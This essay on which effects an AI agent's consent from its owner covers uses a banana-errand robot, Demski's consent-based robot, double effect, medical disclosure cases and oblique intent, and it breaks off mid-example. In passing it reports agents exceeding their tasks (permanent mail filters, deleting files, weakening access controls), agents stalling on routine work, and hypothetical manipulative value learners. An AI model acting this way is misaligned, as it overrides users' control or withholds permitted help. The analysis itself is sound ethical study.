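# Consent for the effects an AI system knows it will cause, and for those it does not foresee

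## The consent-based robot and the problem of its side effects

Informed consent is agreement to an action by someone who understands the consequences that matter to the decision. Surgeons need it before they operate, and researchers need it before they experiment on volunteers. An AI system could in principle follow the same rule, acting only after the person it works for has understood the action and agreed to it. Such a system might be very capable and still not change people's lives without their knowledge.

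The consent rule needs a limit because an action's consequences continue indefinitely. A patient who agrees to an operation doesn't know which strangers will sit longer in traffic because her family drove to the hospital, and no surgeon would think of telling her. An AI system that needed consent for every effect could never act, but one that needed consent only for what it was trying to achieve might cause damage that it fully expected. Consent ought to cover some effects beyond the system's goals but not all of them, and a machine would need those effects specified in a form it can apply.

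### A robot that waits for consent

In January 2019, the AI safety researcher Abram Demski described a consent-based robot in a short post, "Non-Consequentialist Cooperation?", which he offered as a very rough intuition pump. The robot does nothing until it is confident that its owner wants something done and understands the consequences of the robot doing it. The owner is the person who gives the command and whose consent is first in question. Consequentialism is the view that only results make an action right or wrong. The robot departs from this view because it won't act without consent, even when acting would lead to a better result.

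In the post's account, the robot's presence in the house breaks no rule, because the owner put it there. Watching the owner might break one, but the robot has to watch to work out what the owner consents to. The packaging therefore carries prominent warnings, and the robot starts with a high prior probability that the owner has understood them. If it comes to believe otherwise, it may shut itself off. It accepts no commands until it is confident that the owner has read the whole instruction booklet. The booklet recommends that owners begin by saying aloud that they consent to discuss the meaning of their commands. If an owner skips this step, the robot often does nothing and doesn't explain why, because explaining is also an action that nobody has consented to.

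Another recommended command, "Let's discuss how we can work together", lets the robot ask what the owner likes and struggles with, and suggest ways it could help. The robot still does not ask questions designed to reveal as much as possible about the owner's values. Those might be the most useful questions it could ask, but someone who agreed to talk about household jobs has not agreed to them. The owner may also not want the robot to deduce private facts from remarks that slip out, so it has to be careful about what it infers. Demski is unsure how far these limits extend. Nudging a person towards openness may be normal enough in conversation that the owner should expect it, or the booklet could warn of it so that the owner's consent covers it. Watching the owner and guessing at private facts are already side effects that the owner never asked for, though the robot has to do some of both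 to be useful.

### Value learning and the two golems

Demski contrasts his robot with value learning, in which an AI system infers what people value and acts to bring it about. *What is ambitious value learning?* introduces an especially demanding form of this approach, in which the system learns an explicit utility function from human behaviour. A utility function scores courses of events by how good they are, and the system picks the actions with the highest expected score. The aim is to exceed human performance by making the world better for people than they could have made it themselves. Demski's robot also has to learn what its owner wants, but unlike a value learner, it cannot act on what it has learned without the owner's agreement.

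In the suffering golem thought experiment, a creature suffers terribly in every moment of its existence but says it wants to keep living. The question is whether you should kill it. In *Hedonistic vs. Preference Utilitarianism*, Tomasik (2006) describes the underlying dispute as whether to care about an organism's happiness and suffering or about fulfilling what it wants, whatever that may be. A hedonic utilitarian, who counts only pleasure and pain, has reason to kill the golem, while a preference utilitarian has reason to let it live. Demski put the case to Andrew Forrester, who also opposed killing the golem, but on the grounds that it was none of your business. In Forrester's view, you could provide a convenient means of suicide if you liked, and the golem could decide for itself.

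To separate Forrester's answer from the preference utilitarian's, Demski imagined a confused golem. It hates every moment of its existence and would prefer to die, but it cannot admit this to itself and thinks it loves life. With enough reflection it might find out, but not for a long time. A preference utilitarian who counts real preferences above professed ones would struggle to justify leaving it alive. Tomasik leans towards a version of the view that counts idealised preferences, roughly what a being would want if it saw its situation clearly, and on that version the golem's stated wish to live carries little weight. Someone who respects the golem's autonomy would leave it alive. They might talk with it about what it wants, but they would not try to convince it that it wants to die.

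An ambitious value learner would be in the preference utilitarian's position and would have the means to act. In the discussion under *What is ambitious value learning?*, its author grants that a system needs a good model of human mistakes if it is to do better than humans. If such a system has a correct model of the confused golem, it kills the golem without any malfunction. If its model is slightly wrong, it may kill a golem that really does love life. The consent-based robot kills neither golem, but the confused golem goes on suffering.

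### Whether a good value learner would respect autonomy anyway

A reader of Demski's post objected that all this may be unnecessary. People value autonomy, so it can be part of a utility function, and a system that learned human values properly would respect a person's autonomy as much as that person cared about it. The reader asked why autonomy should be imposed on someone who does not care about it.

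Demski replied that the same argument would make corrigibility, the property that lets people correct an AI system or shut it down, unnecessary. A perfect value learner would accept correction whenever we really wanted it to. People build in corrigibility because the value learning may go wrong, and he thinks respect for autonomy is a useful safeguard in the same way. Because the owner has to understand the plan before the robot carries it out, it guards against the evil-genie failure, where a system grants a wish literally with results nobody wanted. It also guards against a system that changes what people want instead of providing it, since such manipulation usually involves deception, and a person the system has deceived has not given informed consent.

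The reader argued that we want corrigibility only for what it gets us but probably want autonomy for its own sake, so a perfect value learner would learn to value autonomy without help. The reader then restated Demski's point to meet this objection, saying that whatever a perfect learner would do, we want autonomy built in in case the learner is imperfect.

That seems right, and the literature on value learning gives it more support than Demski's short reply did. *What is ambitious value learning?* lists ways the method could fail in practice, including acting on the learned utility function before it has settled and meeting circumstances in which the function no longer holds. A comment beneath it suggests that people say they want autonomy and freedom from manipulation when they might be better off letting the AI argue with them about what they care about. One participant replied that they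 want autonomy only because they do not know how to let an AI manipulate them safely. For a person like that, a value learner that wrongly judged its own manipulation to be safe would have grounds to set autonomy aside, and nothing would be left to stop the manipulation.

Someone may also object to a machine studying them to learn their values, but the machine will discover this objection only after it has studied them. Demski accepts this but considers it only somewhat bad, and much less serious than the disasters he has in mind.

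He expects consent to raise essentially all the same conceptual difficulties as value learning, if not more. The robot must infer what the owner believes, for the "informed" part, and what the owner wants, for the "consent" part. Another reader was more hopeful, thinking informed consent less complex to learn than the whole of human values, but also saw a weakness. A somewhat corrigible system would want to become more corrigible, since people would prefer that, whereas consent looks more like a limit placed on the system from outside, which gives it no similar reason to improve.

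*How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* defends relying on rule-like or virtuous motives for safety, but concedes that an AI with some long-term aims of its own might still go rogue through the "nearest unblocked strategy", the plan closest to the forbidden one that its rules allow. For a consent-based robot, that would be a plan the owner has technically agreed to. The robot's safety therefore depends a good deal on which outcomes the agreement covers.

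### Four kinds of outcome

Outcomes differ in how they stand to what the agent was aiming at and to what it knew.

- An *intended outcome* is one the agent acts in order to bring about, as its end or as a means to it.
- A *foreseen outcome* is one the agent predicts its action will cause, whether or not it aims at it.
- A *foreseeable outcome* is one the agent would have predicted had it looked with reasonable care.
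- An *unforeseen effect* is one the agent did not predict when it acted.

These kinds of effects overlap. An agent usually foresees the effects it intends, and it can fail to foresee an effect that was foreseeable. For example, a robot might scratch a wooden floor because it didn't check its wheels for grit, which we would call careless in a person.

The phrase "side effect" has different meanings in ethics and AI safety. In ethics, it means an effect that a person foresees but does not intend. This meaning comes from the doctrine of double effect, which goes back to Thomas Aquinas's discussion of killing in self-defence. Under this doctrine, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* explains, a person may sometimes cause a harm as a "merely foreseen side effect" of bringing about a good end, even when it would be wrong to cause the same harm as a means to that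 end. For example, a bomber who kills civilians to break the enemy's resolve intends their deaths, while one who attacks a military target knowing that civilians will die only foresees them.

In AI safety, "side effect" means any change outside the goal. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published rules for how its models should behave, lists buying tickets, sending emails and deleting a user's files as side effects, along with generating text, which uses the user's time and money. Suppose an owner tells an agent to book a trip and it buys a ticket. An ethicist would call the purchase intended, since it is the means to the trip, but under OpenAI's list it is a side effect. The broad sense also includes effects that nobody predicted. It is the more useful sense for consent, because an owner minds a damaged floor whether or not the robot foresaw the damage. But anyone using it must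 also specify whether the robot foresaw each effect and whether it intended it.

The doctrine does not excuse a harm just because it was foreseen but not intended, though the narrow sense can tempt people to use it that way. The doctrine requires the good to be in proportion to the harm, and plausible versions also require the agent to try to keep the harm small. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a doctor who may not treat the pain of kidney stones with a lethal dose of morphine, even if the doctor aims only to relieve the pain.

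Intended effects are also hard to distinguish from merely foreseen ones. Some harms are so closely tied to the agent's means that philosophers disagree about whether the agent intends them. Joshua Knobe's research has shown that people are more likely to say someone brought about a result intentionally when they disapprove of it. An AI system that learned the distinction from human judgements would probably acquire the same bias, so its record of what it had intended would partly reflect what people disliked.

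### The banana errand

In this illustration, whose numbers are invented, an owner sends a household robot out to buy bananas. (Demski's post has the same errand and the comparison to hurricanes.) Before it leaves, the robot can predict four effects besides the arrival of the bananas.

| Effect | Robot's probability | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| The owner has 3 dollars less | 1 | Intended, as a means |
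| The hall floor gets a scratch | 0.9 | Foreseen, not intended; the owner does not know of it |
| The next customer finds no bananas | 0.3 | Foreseen as a possibility, not intended; the cost falls on a stranger |
| Different hurricanes strike decades later | 1 | Foreseen only as a change of some sort, in an unknown direction |

If the owner must consent to everything, the robot can never leave the house. It can tell the owner about the money, the scratch and even the next customer, but it cannot get informed consent to the hurricanes, because neither of them can predict which towns will be hit and which spared. Staying in also alters the weather, so a strict reading of the rule forbids every option the robot has, unless one follows Demski and attributes its staying in to the owner. If the owner need only consent to the goal, the robot can bring the bananas the owner wants and leave a scratch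 that it was 90% sure it would cause and that the owner might have prevented by putting down a rug. Requiring consent to the means as well would cover the 3 dollars, and would equally cover 300 if the robot chose to pay that much, but it would still not cover the scratch.

Agents already in use sometimes cause side effects nobody requested and sometimes fail to act. *ClawsBench* (2026), a test of AI agents in simulated office software, found that Claude Opus 4.6 set up at least 23 permanent mail filters when the task was a one-time clean-up. In the same tests, Claude Sonnet 4.6, running in the agent program OpenClaw, deliberated instead of acting on routine tasks in 6.8% of runs. A rule requiring consent for every effect would be far worse, because it would produce inaction every time. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) uses the term *harmful success* for cases where a coding agent completes a harmless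 task but does unintended damage along the way, such as deleting unrelated files or weakening access controls. According to the paper, the success itself may hide the damage, much as an owner who sees bananas on the counter has no particular reason to check the hall.

A weaker rule would require the robot to ask about every decision, but not about its effects on the weather. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) predicts that this would also fail, citing cookie banners, which taught people to click without reading. Asking about each step separately can also miss actions that are harmless alone but together amount to something the user ruled out, which are the subject of *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026). For example, the owner might approve rolling down the hall and separately approve carrying a heavy load, without ever learning that doing both at once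 marks the floor.

OpenAI looks for a middle course. It considers confirming every step impractical, so its rules instead require an agreed "scope of autonomy", which lists the sub-goals the model may pursue, the side effects the user will accept and the points at which the model must stop and ask. The model must stay within that scope even when leaving it seems best for the user, which is close to Forrester's answer about the golem. The scope for the banana robot might allow it to spend up to 5 dollars and take up to an hour to return. It would probably not cover damage to the floor, because the owner, who has to agree to the scope, does not know that the floor is at risk.

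## Defining which outcomes a person has consented to

Whether the owner's agreement to the banana errand covers the scratched floor depends on what informed consent is. Demski offered a definition in the comments under his post, after a reader asked how a system could detect that it was infringing someone's autonomy. He answered that it should work from informed consent instead of trying to measure autonomy. On his definition, a person gives informed consent if they want the AI to do something and understand what will follow if it does. What they consent to is "something like a probability distribution on plans", meaning a range of plans that the AI might carry out, each with its own probability. He called the formalisation very rough, and most of its terms do need fixing.

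### Wanting, planning and understanding

People often consent to things they don't want, as when a patient agrees to root canal treatment while dreading it. They can also want something they haven't agreed to. A widow may long for someone to clear out her husband's wardrobe and still be furious if a friend does it without asking. Farzulla (2026), in *The Axiom of Consent*, separates whether people's objectives match from whether they authorised a decision. The framework treats consent as a yes or a no, and reluctant acceptance counts the same as enthusiasm.

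The confused golem case shows that Demski's definition could give the wrong result, depending on what "wants" means. If "wants" refers to the golem's real preference, the definition permits the killing, which Demski meant his thought experiment to rule out, because the golem would prefer to die and knows well enough what being killed involves.

A better condition is that the person has communicated agreement. Bolinger argues in *Moral Risk and Communicating Consent* that communicating consent is enough for consent, partly because other people must be able to tell whether they have permission. A robot needs a clear sign of permission even more than a person does, since it can observe a spoken yes but can only guess what someone wants. Wanting still matters when someone says yes under threat. That person has communicated agreement, but Demski holds that a robot should not infer consent from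 it, so the agreement must also be free.

The distribution over plans lets an owner agree to an errand without choosing the route. Demski's post suggests that the human's own expectations would somehow constrain what the robot may do. Suppose the owner thinks the robot will go to the corner shop with probability 0.95, order a delivery with probability 0.049, and take bananas from a neighbour's kitchen with probability 0.001. A rule allowing any plan with a probability above 0.01 would permit the shop and the delivery and forbid the theft, which seems right. But the probabilities depend on how finely the plans are described. Every exact path to the shop has a probability near zero, so the rule would forbid all of them. If "goes to the shop" is a single plan, the rule would permit both a route that scratches the floor and one that doesn't. The plans therefore have to be grouped by the differences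 the owner cares about, and finding those differences is most of the original problem.

Owners can also attach conditions to their consent, and Chadha's *Conditional Consent* distinguishes a condition on what the consent permits from a condition on whether the person consents at all. An owner who tells a robot "Go to the shop, but don't scratch the floor" permits the errand but not the damage. If the owner instead says "Go only if you won't scratch the floor" and the floor gets scratched, the robot had no permission for any of the errand, including spending the 3 dollars. The two commands therefore differ in *scope*, which is the set of actions and effects that a consent permits.

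Understanding "the consequences" can't mean understanding all of them. A workable definition has to specify who must foresee an effect and which effects are important enough to count.

### Who foresees the effect

Either the robot or the owner may foresee an effect without the other doing so, which gives four cases.

| | The owner foresees the effect | The owner does not foresee it |
|---|---|---|
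| **The robot foresees it** | Consent usually presumed | Consent missing until the robot tells the owner |
| **The robot does not foresee it** | Consent may cover it | The owner accepted a risk, at most |

The scratch belongs in the top right. The owner's agreement isn't informed on this point, but the robot can fix that with one sentence. The robot knows the condition of its wheels and the owner has no particular reason to wonder about them, so it is more natural to expect the robot to raise the issue, even though the owner could have asked.

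Suppose the owner has found fresh scratches after each of the last five errands and sends the robot out again without comment. The robot can usually presume that the owner accepts another scratch. But it needs evidence that the owner knows, because each could foresee the scratches without realizing that the other does. An owner who has seen the scratches may believe that the robot hasn't, and may expect it to take more care once it notices. Healey (2022) argues in *Consent, Interaction, and the Value of Shared Understanding* that consent is valuable in close relationships partly because each person understands that the other treats it as a limit on what they may do. Healey doesn't make this claim about household machines, but a robot has a simpler reason to seek shared understanding, since without it the robot may mistake the owner's trust for permission.

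In the bottom-left case, the owner knows that the floor marks easily and the robot does not. An owner who says nothing can hardly complain later of not having been informed. But the consent may not cover the scratch, because the owner might have assumed that the robot knew about floors. A householder who lets a plumber walk across a soft floor in boots might make the same assumption about the plumber.

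Suppose that during a robot's errand, a piece of grit scratches the floor, and neither the robot nor the owner foresaw it. The owner knew errands sometimes go wrong and may have accepted that general risk, but did not agree to this scratch. How far a person can consent to unknown risks is a separate problem, and a robot has to prepare for it before acting.

Only the top row of the table can guide the robot while it is deciding. A robot that hasn't predicted a scratch can't know whether the owner has, so the bottom row is useful only afterwards, when people ask who was at fault. To use the top row, the robot has to estimate what its action will do and what the owner already believes. The table also shows foresight as either present or absent, although it comes in degrees, and both law and computer science have tests for what counts as foresight.

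### Whether foreseeing a result means agreeing to it

David Boonin, a philosopher who defends abortion rights, makes a serious case against the presumption in the top left. He rejects the argument, made by some opponents of abortion, that a woman who has sex knowing she might become pregnant has tacitly agreed to let a fetus use her body. His reasons concern consent in general, so one can assess them without taking a side on abortion.

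*The Limping Violinist* (Ramirez 2022) retells Boonin's best-known case, from *A Defense of Abortion*. Ted takes all the cash out of his pocket so that he can sit comfortably, puts it on a restaurant table, forgets it when he leaves, and has to go back for it. He put the money there voluntarily and could foresee that he might leave it behind, but he has not agreed to let the waiter keep it. Boonin allows that someone who voluntarily brings about a state of affairs may have consented to its burdens. He denies that someone has consented to them merely because they voluntarily did something that they foresaw *might* lead to that state of affairs.

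In *Beyond Roe* (2019), Boonin argues that an act counts as tacit consent only where people widely recognise it as a way of intentionally communicating agreement (quoted in van der Breggen, *About consent and pregnancy*, 2022). Ordering lasagne in a restaurant counts as agreeing to pay for it because, by convention, customers pay for what they order. If the government paid for all restaurant meals, the same order would not commit the customer to paying. Boonin argues that no convention makes having sex a way of communicating agreement.

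Van der Breggen, who opposes abortion, finds it odd to consent to a cause and not to its known effects. Someone who lights a match in a room full of gasoline can't claim to have consented to the match alone. But van der Breggen writes that such a person consents to "accepting responsibility" for the consequences, and responsibility is different from consent. Heathwood (2020), in *Handout on the Responsibility Objection*, separates the two and considers responsibility the better basis for the argument against Boonin. The person with the match is to blame for the fire without having agreed to burn. Similarly, an owner who knew about the scratches may have to pay for the repair without having given the robot permission to cause them.

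Ramirez, another critic of Boonin, reports Rachel Crawford's reply that a gambler who puts everything on 15 and loses can't tell the casino he consented to the bet but not to the loss. Boonin can answer that placing chips is a conventional way of agreeing to pay if you lose. Ramirez then objects to this appeal to convention. If abortion would still be permissible in a society where sex did conventionally signal consent to pregnancy, then convention isn't what makes it permissible. If it would not be, then a serious moral question depends on local custom, and parents in a society with no convention about feeding newborns could let them starve. This is a good objection to basing a duty to a child on convention. It is a much weaker objection to the idea that convention settles what "go and get some bananas" means, since the meaning of a command does depend on custom.

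Ramirez, following Scott Klusendorf, replies more radically that people consent only to actions and never to consequences. You can consent to buying a lottery ticket, but it makes no sense to say that you consented to winning. If this is right, Boonin's distinction between consenting to an act and consenting to its result never applies. But this doesn't settle what the robot's owner agreed to. The robot rolls down the hall and scratches the floor in a single movement of its wheels, so we still have to decide whether the owner agreed to that movement as an errand or as an errand that damages the floor.

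Boonin seems right that foreseeing an effect is not the same as agreeing to it. An owner who says "Go, but mind the floor" expects a scratch but has not agreed to it. Still, his restaurant case differs from the robot's. The owner's command is a message to the robot, whereas Ted's cash was not a message to anyone. There was also only a chance that Ted would forget his money, while the robot is 90% sure of the scratch. When both parties expect an effect, each knows that the other expects it, and the owner says "go" without mentioning it, the owner's silence is fairly good evidence of acceptance, though a single remark can overturn it.

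### How far an agreement extends

In *Rethinking Informed Consent in Bioethics* (2007), Neil Manson and Onora O'Neill explain why consenting to an act does not automatically mean consenting to its known consequences. They treat consent as an attitude towards an action under some description. A patient who agrees to "a blood test" has not agreed to "a test for Huntington's disease", even if the needle, the blood and the laboratory are the same. Manson and O'Neill also treat consent as a waiver, by which a person sets aside particular claims against particular people and keeps the rest. Patients who agree to surgery waive their claim not to be cut by the surgeon, but not their claim to privacy.

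The owner has a claim that nobody take their money and another that nobody damage their house. By sending the robot to buy bananas, the owner waives the first claim for about 3 dollars but not the second, which covers the scratch. The owner doesn't waive the second claim just by knowing about the damage, but knowing makes a waiver possible, because people can't waive a claim over something they have never considered.

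People rarely list the claims they are waiving when they consent. Manson and O'Neill accept that no consent can be completely specific, so something besides the words has to determine what it covers. Tom Dougherty's *The Scope of Consent* (2021) argues that consent is behaviour expressing a person's will about how someone else may act, and that certain evidence about how to interpret this behaviour determines which actions it permits. On that account, consent covers a known consequence when the evidence supports interpreting it that way. For example, if a person's floors had been scratched five times and they had never complained, that would support reading their consent to include scratches, but saying "mind the floor" would defeat that reading.

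Dougherty's account suits a machine because it relies on evidence available to both parties, whereas an account based on the owner's private intentions would rely on something the robot can't observe. But evidence can be misleading. An owner who dislikes confrontation may say nothing about scratches for months and resent every one of them. By Dougherty's standard, the robot would then have permission, or something close to it, even though the owner is unhappy. What a command permits without such a history needs separate treatment.

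### Which consequences the person has to understand

Doctors have the same problem as the robot, because they foresee far more than their patients do and can't tell them everything. Under the legal standard of *materiality*, a doctor must disclose the risks that would matter to the patient's decision. Two cases did the most to establish this standard.

In 1959 a neurosurgeon in Washington, William Spence, operated on the spine of Jerry Canterbury, a 19-year-old with severe back pain. When Canterbury's mother asked whether the operation was serious, Spence told her it was no more serious than any other. The day after surgery Canterbury fell from his hospital bed, and within hours he lost the use of his legs. He still needed crutches years later. Spence testified that about 1% of such operations lead to paralysis even without a fall. He had not mentioned this risk, because he thought doing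 so might frighten patients away from surgery they needed.

In *Canterbury v. Spence* (1972), a federal appeals court held that a risk is material when a reasonable person in the patient's position would be likely to attach significance to it in deciding about the treatment, and it refused to let medical custom determine what patients are told. A doctor need not discuss dangers the patient has already discovered, or those everybody knows come with any operation, such as infection. In the table's terms, the doctor may stay silent about an effect that both parties foresee.

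*Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board*, which the UK Supreme Court decided in 2015, concerned a birth in Scotland in 1999. Nadine Montgomery was a small woman with diabetes, a condition that tends to produce large babies. Diabetic mothers had a 9–10% risk of shoulder dystocia, in which the baby's shoulders get stuck after the head has emerged. Montgomery had told her obstetrician that she was worried about the baby's size, but the obstetrician did not mention this risk. The baby's shoulders got stuck, it took 12 minutes to free him, and he was left with cerebral palsy.

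The obstetrician had kept quiet because the chance of grave harm to the baby was very small. According to the evidence, the risk of a trapped umbilical cord causing cerebral palsy or death was below 0.1%. But the court thought the 9–10% risk of an obstetric emergency was plainly material in itself. It adopted the reasonable-person test and added that a risk is also material if the doctor knows, or ought to know, that the particular patient would consider it significant.

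The court also said that a percentage alone cannot determine whether a risk is material. In Canterbury's case a 1% risk was enough to require disclosure, but a robot needn't mention a 1% chance of adding a scratch to a badly scratched floor. Severity, probability and the alternatives all count. If repairing the floor costs 40 dollars, the expected damage at a probability of 0.9 is 36 dollars, far more than a bunch of bananas is worth to most people. At 0.001 it is 4 cents. A robot could use such calculations to screen out trivial effects, but they would overlook an owner who laid the floor with their late father and would not sell it at any price. The test in *Montgomery* covers such an owner, provided that the robot knows, or ought to know, why the floor matters to them.

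An effect can be material without being a reason to refuse. An owner who is told about the scratch might still want the bananas and put down a rug. The *Canterbury* court asked first whether the risk was significant enough to disclose, and separately, for compensation, whether a prudent patient would have declined the operation if told. A robot that reported only the effects likely to make its owner cancel the errand would not tell this owner about the scratch.

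Both doctors' reasons for staying silent also counted against them. Spence feared that his patients would refuse surgery, and the obstetrician believed that women who heard about shoulder dystocia would ask for a caesarean. Both expected the information to change the decision, which is very strong evidence that it was material. The robot can apply this test to itself fairly mechanically. If its reason for not mentioning an effect is that the owner would then say no, it has to mention the effect.

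Both patients sued for negligence, so the courts decided whether the doctors had failed in their duty to inform. They did not hold that the operation or the birth had gone ahead without any consent. A consent-based robot needs a stricter rule, under which its permission does not cover any material effect it foresaw but did not disclose. That would be harsh as a rule for suing people, but the robot applies it before acting, when following it usually takes only a short conversation.

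### Intention as the rival line

The principle of double effect, the source of the ethicist's sense of "side effect", instead distinguishes outcomes by whether the agent intends them. In its traditional form, it allows an act that has a bad effect if four conditions are met: the act is good or neutral in itself, the agent intends only the good effect, the bad effect is not the means to the good one, and the reason for acting is serious enough to justify the harm.

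The scratch could well pass the test. Rolling down a hall is a neutral act, the robot's aim is to get bananas, and scratching the floor does not help it get them. The only doubt is whether the benefit is proportionate to the damage, and the robot would decide that itself by weighing the owner's supper against the owner's floor, with the owner learning the result on coming home.

A consent rule has to draw its line at foresight rather than intention. On the usual view, which Healey calls the Gate Opener Model, the function of consent is to give people control over whether others may act within their own domain, such as their body or property. Healey thinks this view is incomplete but keeps control as part of the account. An owner who doesn't know about the scratch has lost that control whether or not the robot meant to scratch the floor. Spence did not intend the paralysis, and the obstetrician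 did not intend the baby to get stuck. Judged by their intentions, neither doctor did much wrong, but their patients still didn't know what they were agreeing to.

A defender of double effect would say that this mistakes the principle for a substitute for consent. Surgeons who satisfy all four conditions still need the patient's agreement. A robot that could have asked for a rug but didn't also fails the more careful versions of the principle, because it has not kept the harm small.

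The defender can also say that the principle is itself partly about consent. Warren Quinn argued in a 1989 paper on the doctrine that it gives people a kind of veto over attempts to improve the world by making use of them. They have no comparable veto over harm that is only a side effect of what others do, because a veto over every foreseen harm would bring ordinary life to a stop. The customer who finds no bananas left has suffered a foreseen harm, but nobody thinks the robot needed that person's permission to shop. The argument is strong for strangers, and it bears on whose consent the robot needs. It is weaker for the owner, because the robot can ask the owner, and the owner's own floor is at risk.

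An agent's intentions also affect what it will do next. If a robot expects its wheels to scratch a floor and they happen to miss, it won't try again if it merely foresaw the scratch. But it will try again if it wanted the scratch, perhaps so that its owner would order new flooring from the robot's maker. A rule based on foresight alone would wrongly treat these two robots alike. The consent rule can account for the difference because almost any owner would consider the robot's motive material. The second robot would have to disclose its purpose as well as the scratch, and the owner would presumably refuse.

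### A working definition

Informed consent takes more than agreement and an understanding of the consequences that matter: the person must also communicate the agreement freely. A *material effect* is one that would matter to that person's decision whether to agree, or to the terms on which they would agree. The owner's consent covers an effect that the robot foresees when:

- the owner has freely communicated agreement to the action that causes it;
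- the effect is not material, or the owner expects it too and the robot has good evidence of this;
- nothing the owner has said or done excludes it.

The definition keeps Demski's requirement of understanding but requires communicated agreement instead of wanting. A robot can't use ignorance of an effect as an excuse if it would have predicted that effect by taking reasonable care.

In the scratched floor example, the owner has agreed clearly enough to the errand. The scratch has a probability of 0.9 and costs more to repair than the bananas are worth, so it is material to nearly any owner of a good wooden floor. The owner doesn't expect it, so the consent does not cover it, and the robot has to tell the owner about the likely scratch before it moves.

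Suppose a robot tells its owner that its wheels will probably mark the hall floor. If the owner answers "That's fine, it needs sanding anyway", the consent now covers the scratch. If the owner puts down a rug, the robot no longer expects a scratch and can go without permission for one. If the owner says "Well, be careful", the owner knows about the scratch and has told the robot to go, but has also asked it to avoid the damage. The robot may already be as careful as it can be. If it still puts the probability of a scratch at 0.9, it should say so and wait for another answer.

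## Establishing what the robot knows its action will cause

The scratch counted as foreseen because the example supplied the robot with a probability of 0.9 for it. A real robot would have to calculate that probability itself, using a model that predicts the effects of its actions. Someone would also have to decide how probable an effect must be to count as foreseen, and in how much detail the robot should describe effects when it calculates their probabilities.

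### Forecasts, thresholds and descriptions

Some very capable machines make no forecasts of this kind. *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (Ashton, 2021) lists what an agent needs in order to intend a result, including its own causal model for predicting what its actions will lead to. Model-free reinforcement learning has produced superhuman players of several games, but as Ashton notes, it may not explicitly predict any outcome. Such a system learns by trial and error how much reward tends to follow each action. A banana robot built this way might store a high value for leaving through the hall but have no representation of the floor. It would scratch the floor on nine errands out of ten without foreseeing the damage.

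If the robot does have a predictive model, the simplest rule is that it foresees an effect when the model assigns that effect at least a threshold probability, given the action. The threshold makes a large difference to the banana errand.

| Effect | Robot's probability | Threshold 0.99 | Threshold 0.9 | Threshold 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The owner has 3 dollars less | 1 | Foreseen | Foreseen | Foreseen |
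| The hall floor gets a scratch | 0.9 | Not foreseen | Foreseen | Foreseen |
| The next customer finds no bananas | 0.3 | Not foreseen | Not foreseen | Foreseen |
| Later hurricanes differ in some way | 1 | Foreseen | Foreseen | Foreseen |
| A hurricane hits a particular town that would have escaped | Close to 0 | Not foreseen | Not foreseen | Not foreseen |

If the threshold were near-certainty, the robot could leave without mentioning the scratch. A threshold of 0.3 would also include the effect on the next customer, although foreseeing a stranger's disappointment doesn't settle whether anyone has to consent to it. The scratch has a probability of exactly 0.9, the middle threshold, so a rule that required *more* than 0.9 would exclude it.

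The hurricanes appear twice because their probability depends on how the robot describes them. The same is true of the scratch. Suppose the hall has 18 floorboards and the robot expects at most one scratch, with a probability of 0.05 for each board. If it considered the boards one by one, it would foresee no scratch at any of the three thresholds. It has to add the probabilities for all the boards before applying a threshold, because the owner cares whether the floor is scratched, not which board has the scratch.

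An automated system can also make a rare accident likely just by repeating an action, as Ashton points out. If a robot has a 0.5% chance of breaking a window on each errand and runs one errand a day, it has an 84% chance of breaking at least one window in a year. The robot would never foresee a broken window if it checked each errand separately.

The robot therefore shouldn't rely much on a probability threshold. Whether an effect is material depends on both its probability and its severity, so the robot should use the probability itself when judging materiality instead of reducing it to a yes or no. It still needs some cut-off to avoid considering endless remote possibilities, but this can be low, and even lower for grave harms.

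### Virtual certainty and oblique intent

English judges have argued about the threshold for decades, because murder requires an intention to kill or to cause really serious injury, and some killers foresee a death without wanting it. In *Hyam* (1974), a woman burned down a rival's house and killed the children inside. Three of the five judges upheld her conviction, one because she foresaw serious harm as highly probable, another because she foresaw it as probable, and the third because she foresaw a serious risk of it.

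The present test comes from the House of Lords' decision in *R v Woollin* (1998). Woollin lost his temper and threw his three-month-old son onto a hard surface, fracturing the baby's skull and killing him. The prosecution accepted that he hadn't wanted to cause serious injury. The trial judge told the jury that they could find intention if Woollin had realised there was a "substantial risk" of serious injury, and they convicted him of murder. The House of Lords held that this wording blurred the line between intention and recklessness, and substituted a conviction for manslaughter. If the defendant's purpose was not to kill or seriously injure, a jury may find intention only if death or serious injury was virtually certain, barring some unforeseen intervention, and the defendant knew it. Lord Steyn summed up the rule as "a result foreseen as virtually certain is an intended result". The definition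 may still change, since *Homicide law* (2025), by the Law Commission, which proposes legal reforms in England and Wales, reopened the question of mental elements without taking a position.

Recklessness, which in English law means knowingly taking an unreasonable risk, is a better guide to consent than virtual certainty. A scratch with a probability of 0.9 isn't virtually certain, so the robot wouldn't intend it by that standard, but it would be reckless to go ahead without mentioning the risk. The courts had reasons for a high threshold that don't apply to consent. Murder carries a mandatory life sentence, and a killer who doesn't meet the test can still be guilty of manslaughter. If a robot's threshold is too low, its owner hears an unnecessary warning.

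Lawyers call the *Woollin* kind of intention *oblique intent*, as opposed to the direct intent of someone who acts in order to bring a result about. On Ashton's definition, an agent obliquely intends a side effect when it acts to bring about some other result and, by its own estimate at the time, at least one of these is almost certain:

- the action will cause the side effect;
- the action will cause the side effect if the intended result comes about.

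Ashton (2021), in *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent*, turns "almost certain" into an adjustable threshold and shows why the second condition is needed. In the paper's example, a plane's owner puts a bomb on board to collect the insurance. The bomb has only a 1.5% chance of exploding, so the passengers will probably live, but if the plan works, they will die. Without the second condition, the owner could avoid a finding of oblique intent by using a less reliable bomb.

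The same condition is useful for consent. Suppose the floor marks only under a heavy load, and the owner wants a full crate of bananas, which the shop has one day in five. The robot's overall probability of marking the floor is at most 0.2, but if it brings the crate home, as the owner wants, it will almost certainly mark the floor. The robot should tell the owner this as well as the overall probability of damage.

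### Aiming at an outcome and predicting it

Ashton's definition takes for granted that we know which result the agent intends. A causal model, which is a set of variables with equations for how each depends on the others, can help to identify it. The banana errand needs only a few variables:

- The robot goes or stays.
- The wheels have grit in them with probability 0.9, whatever the robot does.
- The robot pays if it goes.
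- Bananas arrive if the robot pays.
- The floor gets a scratch if the robot goes and there is grit.

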